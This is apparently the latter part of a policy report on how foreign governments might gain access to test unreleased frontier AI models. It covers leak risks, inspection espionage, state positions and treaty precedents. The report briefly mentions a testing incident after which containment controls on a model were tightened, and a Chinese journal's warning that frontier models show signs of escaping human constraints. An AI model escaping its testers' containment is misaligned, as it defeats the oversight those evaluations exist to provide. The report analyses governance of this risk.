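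AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A tester that fails to contain a model can therefore lose weeks of testing even if the host state does not interfere.

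In November, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for anyone running such tests. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived logins and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A developer could make these measures a condition of access. It could also host the hacking range itself and let foreign testers log in, although one badly configured range would affect everyone's tests.

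### Spies among the inspectors

The best-known case of espionage through inspections involved equipment as well as people. The UN Special Commission, which searched for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991, relied heavily on experts and technology lent by governments. In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post reported, in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, that American intelligence services had used UN teams and equipment for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge.

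Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and the spying gave it a real grievance to use. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from their governments.

Like Iraq, an AI developer would have foreign governments sending people and equipment onto its premises. A computer that inspectors leave running between visits would be a good place to hide a listening device. To reduce that risk, the developer could buy the hardware itself, and the inspectors could install their software once both sides had checked it. Or the inspectors could bring two identical machines and let the developer choose one to take apart.

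The risk of leaks from borrowed staff is harder to manage, because they go back to careers in their own governments. An agency that employs its own people avoids some of this risk, if it can hire enough of them.

### Findings that governments can use

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said they had told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

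The United States briefed Britain on the discovery. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Britain learned of it because the United States chose to share it, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Britain found out through its access to the models.

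The details of an ordinary software flaw soon become less dangerous, once the supplier has repaired it and users have installed the update. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm can take years because it is built into so many systems, and the finding stays dangerous throughout that time. Both developers brought forward their own move to the newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027.

Withholding the working method would not be enough here, because a capable rival could work out where to look from the algorithm's name alone. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others will probably find them too, and secrecy may give governments only a limited time to prepare.

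A government that learns of a cryptographic weakness can protect its own systems, read other people's messages, or try to do both. This equally strengthens the American argument for seeing new models first and the case for foreign access. Governments outside the small group that is briefed use much the same cryptography, and without access they can't know that they need to protect their systems quickly.

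An institute with access to the same models might have found the weaknesses itself. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring testers to report dangerous dual-use capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. A foreign institute would also need to know whether it could warn its own government and, if so, which officials. Any agreement on access should settle this in advance, because it would be hard to negotiate calmly in the hours after such a discovery.

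### What the designs add

The table applies the formula to some versions of the four designs, assuming every party has a 2% chance of a leak each year. It counts the parties with access to the model separately from those that hold the findings, because the two numbers can be quite different. It leaves out the risk of a leak from the developer.

| Example | Outside systems that can reach the model | Chance that access leaks | Outside parties with the findings | Chance that findings leak |
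|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bilateral agreement | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Four bilateral agreements | 4 | 8% | 4 | 8% |
| Pool of ten, all testing | 10 | 18% | 10 | 18% |
| Pool of ten, two testing for the rest | 2 | 4% | 10 | 18% |
| Inspectors from six governments | 0 | None by this route | 6 | 11% |
| Agency with 13 members | 1 | 2% | 14 | 25% |

A single bilateral agreement adds the least risk of leaks, but a developer with several agreements is exposed about as much as it would be in a pool of the same size. An institute such as AISI also holds findings from several developers, so a break-in there could hurt all of them.

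A pool can reduce the model's exposure by letting only its best-protected members test it, but the findings are just as exposed if all ten members still receive them in full. If only two institutes held the details of a flaw and the rest got a summary, the risk of those details leaking would be about 4% instead of 18%.

The 11% figure for inspectors overstates the danger because it applies to a cleared report without working attacks or training secrets. The larger risk is that inspectors will pass on what they remember, and rotation increases that risk because more people serve. A six-person team that replaces two members every two months would use about 60 people in five years. If each of them had a 0.5% chance of passing something on in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 26%. With two-year terms, only about 20 people would have served, and the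 chance would be about 10%. Each would know more, and some of what the earliest inspectors knew would be out of date, but longer terms look better on secrecy alone.

The agency's figures depend most on where it tests models. If its staff work on the developers' servers, it adds one outside system, provided the agency's security is as good as a national institute's. If developers send their models to a secure agency site, that site could hold the weights of every frontier model at once, making it the most valuable target for thieves in any of these designs. There is little reason to build such a site when the agency can test models on the developers' servers.

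The agency also has the most readers, but a power-station flaw that affects only Canada needn't go to all 13 governments. If the agency sent the details to Canada alone, two outside parties would hold them instead of 14, and the chance of a leak would fall from 25% to about 4%. The other members would have to accept sometimes receiving less, and trust the agency's staff to notice when a flaw affects them too.

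## Which designs governments and developers would accept

All four designs need at least the tacit consent of the US government, and some need much more. For a bilateral agreement or pooled testing, it only has to refrain from objecting. Rotating inspectors need visas and perhaps export licences, which officials have to grant. A treaty needs a president willing to sign it, 67 votes in a full Senate and probably a new law. An administration with little enthusiasm for foreign testing could therefore allow bilateral agreements and pooled testing for years without ever taking the steps that inspectors or a treaty would require.

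### The United States

At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

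Trump has also sounded more flexible. Earlier in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September provides for outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

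These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the administration objects much less to model testing than to foreigners making rules for American companies. In October it reportedly dropped its request to delay British tests. A foreign government will therefore do better if it presents testing as help for American agencies and avoids the word "oversight". If Congress ever turns the accord into law, defining "outside evaluator" to include allied institutes would increase foreign access more than most summit declarations do.

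The United States gains from allied testing. AISI's staff cost American taxpayers nothing, and their tests of o1 gave CAISI a second opinion it needed. Japanese and Singaporean testers can catch harmful answers in languages that American testers may not read. Allied power stations and phone networks run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that testers find in an allied country may well exist in the United States.

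American companies also want foreign customers to trust them. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users had lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June purely because of a domestic American decision, which Europe had no say in and no right to appeal. A government that has tested a model itself and expects to keep access to it has less reason to pay for a European alternative.

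Most of these gains come from a few institutes with good testers, so the United States would probably lose interest in sharing access well before it offered any to Kenya.

### China

China has been much keener than the United States on new international AI bodies. In October 2023 it supported talks on an institution within the UN framework, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But these proposals are mostly about sharing technology, helping poorer countries and aligning standards. Such an organisation could operate for years without giving foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models.

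Chinese official language about the dangers of AI became much stronger in late 2026. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

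An essay is weak evidence of what a government would sign, though, and a domestic safety law could be strict without admitting any foreigners.

An arrangement that covers only American models doesn't need China's consent, but a treaty without China would offer the United States little.

A much smaller trade might be possible first. China could give foreign institutes ten working days with open-weight models before their release, in exchange for the same early access to American models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this would reveal little that they weren't about to publish. American developers would be giving up more, since their weights stay secret. For now, Trump has ruled out this sort of cooperation.

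### The September call

The governments that most want access have said so jointly in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched at the UN on 21 September 2026. A few days earlier, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in an interview that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

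The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks".
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
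3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The wording on evaluators only weakly supports foreign access. The leaders don't define "sufficient", and a company could satisfy the request by inviting METR and no foreign government. They address the request to companies and ask nothing specific of host states, although a host state cut off access in June. The request for an institution comes closer to a treaty-based agency, but the leaders ask UN members only to explore it.

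At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland had two signatories, which probably explains why some accounts, including Aguirre's, give the number of countries as 22. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The call stayed open, so more leaders may have signed since.

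The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc. The signatories included many governments that want to see frontier models, but not the United States or China, which host nearly all the leading developers. Five of the Network's ten members had signed (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), enough to start a pool if a developer were willing to join.

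### Britain and the G20

According to the Cabinet Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants to broker a global agreement with common safety standards, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government kept to this plan after leaders met in Paris in November.

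The G20 has the right members for an agreement on access, including the United States, China, Japan, India and the EU. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. In 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could adopt AI standards the same way in 2027, but that wouldn't give anyone access to American laboratories.

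A realistic aim for 2027 would be a short political commitment in which each member promises not to delay another member's tests for more than ten working days, and to say publicly when it does. Trump might accept this more readily than anything called regulation, because it would limit governments and put no new duty on companies. The commitment would be easy to break, but British diplomats could have cited it in September 2026 had it existed then.

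Britain's interests are mixed. It already has better access than almost anyone and would have to share that advantage in a pool. Its other recent deals suggest some caution. In November it agreed with Norway that AISI and AI Norway would exchange testing methods and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, and it doesn't promise Norway access to any model.

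### What developers have backed

In July 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune 2026). In September Sam Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models. Amodei has since proposed a legal requirement for evaluators inside laboratories. These leaders accept outside testing, but they may not want ten foreign governments to do it.

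The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of November's Paris meeting, shows how much companies will commit to in writing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller developers signed it, agreeing to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company can keep giving AISI a week with each model, and can probably keep giving Kenya no access.

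Governments and companies also jointly promised to establish a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. These steps would make pooled testing easier. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Going by these lists, leaders from all ten Network members except South Korea and the United States have signed the September call, the Paris declaration or both.

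The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States didn't sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta didn't sign either. Google's AI laboratory has the most generous published agreement with Britain, so a company can evidently accept an agreement with one government and still decline to sign a text with nine governments.

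A company would prefer separate deals because it can choose governments it trusts, give each a different depth of access, and end one deal without upsetting the others. It may also hope for public contracts or new data centres in return.

A common standard treats competitors alike, and it saves work when several governments want access. Suppose each separate agreement takes a developer ten weeks of staff time, while a common standard takes 20 weeks to set up and three more for each government. With two governments, separate agreements take less time, at 20 weeks against 26. With three governments they take slightly more, at 30 weeks against 29, and with ten they take twice as long, at 100 weeks against 50. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern. Developers have little reason to want a pool until several governments ask for access, which may be why Britain's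 arrangements have stayed bilateral for so long.

A small developer would want a common standard sooner than a large one would, because it can't spare staff for even two or three separate negotiations. A common standard also removes the worry that a rival will skip an awkward test and launch first. But companies will resist a standard that copies the strictest government's demands, and their fear of one is reasonable because the EU can fine them.

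### Prospects for each design

The table gives rough judgements of what the parties might accept by the end of 2028, assuming no great change in American policy.

| Design | Hardest party to persuade | At AL1 | At AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | The developer, if the government has little to offer | Works for Britain; likely for a few more allies | Possible for Britain, in small steps |
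| Pooled testing | Developers, then the US government | Plausible for four to six institutes | Unlikely |
| Rotating inspectors | The US government | Possible as a trial visit by close allies | Unlikely, though this is where inspectors would be most useful |
| Treaty-based agency | The US Senate and president | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

A pool of four to six members could consist of Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, with or without France. The companies would find the EU AI Office harder to accept. Leaving it out would make a deal easier but exclude the only candidate with a legal right of access.

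### How long similar arrangements took

The arrangements that need least from the host have also been the quickest to set up.

| Arrangement | Starting point | First working result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's access to developers' models | Companies' promises, June 2023 | AISI is testing unreleased models, February 2024 | 8 months |
| The Network | Launch in Seoul, May 2024 | First joint test results, November 2024 | 6 months |
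| IAEA | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | Just over 3½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | Treaty in force, April 1997 | 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Negotiations open, January 1994 | Not yet in force | Nearly 33 years so far |

The comparison flatters the Network, whose first result was a test of a model that anyone could download.

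The time needed to set up an agency seems to depend more on how much the strongest members give up than on how many countries join. The IAEA had dozens of founding members but took less than four years to set up, mainly because it offered them nuclear technology and inspected very little at first. The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer, and it required the United States and Russia to destroy their stockpiles and open private chemical plants to foreign inspectors.

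The United States would have to give up more for a testing treaty than it did for the IAEA in 1957, but less than it did for the chemical weapons treaty. A reasonable guess is that the agency would start work four to eight years after serious talks began. If those talks had to wait for a new president in January 2029, it would start between 2033 and 2037.

A treaty can stall even after governments agree on its text, as the test-ban treaty has. Governments finished it in under three years, but it takes effect only when all 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China has signed without ratifying. About 300 stations already monitor for explosions under the treaty, but on-site inspections, which a government seeking access to AI models would want most, can't begin until it is in force.

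A testing treaty should therefore take effect among whichever states ratify it. It wouldn't open American laboratories without American consent, but Britain, Canada and Japan could hire the staff and build the secure systems while they waited for it.

### Small steps first, or a treaty first

People who want stronger international oversight disagree about whether weaker arrangements are worth pursuing. Belfield proposes a phased agency in the hope that modest cooperation will build trust and working methods that make stronger commitments possible. Others think modest arrangements let leaders claim to have acted. The French group CeSIA said the Paris declaration was too weak. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September call but wants every country to act at once, with licences for developers, criminal liability for executives and a market ban for companies that can't meet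 basic safety requirements.

Advocates and opponents of small steps can both cite the history of nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had wanted a complete ban but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted about seven, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Opponents of small steps fear roughly what happened next: public pressure declined once fallout did, the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and governments didn't finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996.

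From 1976, scientists from many countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect underground nuclear explosions, and they ran several trial exchanges of data. Their work is a large part of why negotiators could finish the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty so quickly in 1996. This technical cooperation made a good treaty possible, but it didn't win enough votes in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty.

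How much a modest agreement gives up depends largely on whether a stronger one was available. If the alternative to the 1963 treaty was no treaty, the small step gave up little. As a rough illustration for AI, suppose a testing treaty has a 5% chance of being agreed in any year and takes effect the year after. Over ten years, governments can expect about 2.0 years under the treaty. If a modest arrangement halves the annual chance to 2.5%, they can expect about 1.1 years, a loss of 0.9. But they also have the modest arrangement for the other 8.9 years, which makes up for the loss if each of those years is worth at least about a tenth of a year under the treaty.

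If the treaty's chance is 40% a year and the modest arrangement halves it to 20%, about two years under the treaty are lost and the modest arrangement lasts only 4.5 years. To make up for that loss, each year of the modest arrangement would have to be worth about 44% of a treaty year.

Trump opposes any international scheme, so the case that gives a treaty a 5% chance looks much closer to the truth, and governments should take the modest arrangements they can get. The best counterargument is that the chance of a treaty could jump after a disaster, and a government satisfied with its own access might not push for more then.

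Coordinated expiry dates would help governments seek better terms. Google DeepMind's agreement with Britain ends around the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next American president takes office. If other agreements expired at about the same time, governments would have to renegotiate together when a better deal might be possible.

Some of the dispute is also only apparent, because the measures Aguirre wants are national laws. Britain could bar untested models from its market next year without a treaty and still keep its memoranda with the companies, though the companies might become less forthcoming.

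### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski avoid betting on a single arrangement. Writing in August 2026, after the June shutdown, they propose six layers for countries that depend on other people's frontier models:

- negotiated guarantees of access
- control over inference, meaning the computers on which models run
- open-weight models as a hedge
- pooled regional capability
- long-term development of talent
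- investment in basic cyber security

Cost and the concentration of computing power rule out training a rival frontier model for all but a handful of states. The cost of staying at the frontier grows 2 to 3.5 times every year, so after three years a government would need 8 to 43 times its original budget to keep up. Two countries hold about 90% of the computing power.

The layers fail in different circumstances. An American order like the one in June could end a guarantee of access, but it couldn't switch off a downloaded model on a server in Oslo. That model would be less capable, and its licence or supply of updates could become a political problem. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than most people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Cyber security helps even if every other layer fails, since basic lapses still account for most successful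 break-ins.

For testing, the other five layers can't replace the first. A Norwegian team can become very good at testing by practising on Kimi K3, but it still won't know what an unreleased American model can do. The practice does give Norway something to offer, because a developer has more reason to talk to a government with skilled testers. A government that can manage without a particular model for a few months can also more easily refuse poor terms.

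A small country would have difficulty with all six layers because they draw on the same few experts. It would probably do best to start with cyber security and talent, which it can work on without anyone else's permission, and to join a pool instead of negotiating alone.

### Events that could change the prospects

A serious accident could make governments much more willing to agree. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by October a treaty was in force that requires states to warn one another about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Governments agreed to the treaty quickly partly because it was narrow. After a comparable AI accident, they could probably agree within months to report incidents and perhaps to share test results. Agreeing on a right to examine any unreleased model in that time would be much harder.

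A Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones might have the largest effect on which designs governments would accept. The US government would then be asking for access instead of granting it, and reciprocal testing would look more attractive. It could also react by sharing less with everybody, at least at first.

A third American withdrawal would push more governments towards market bans and open models. Congress might respond by exempting allied testers from export controls, particularly if American companies were losing sales. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 could have a similar effect, because they give every government a concrete example of something it would want to know early, although officials who prefer secrecy can cite the same example.

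Prospects for foreign access could also worsen quickly. If a foreign institute leaked an unpatched flaw and criminals used it against American hospitals, developers would have a strong reason to refuse access to every other institute, including careful ones.
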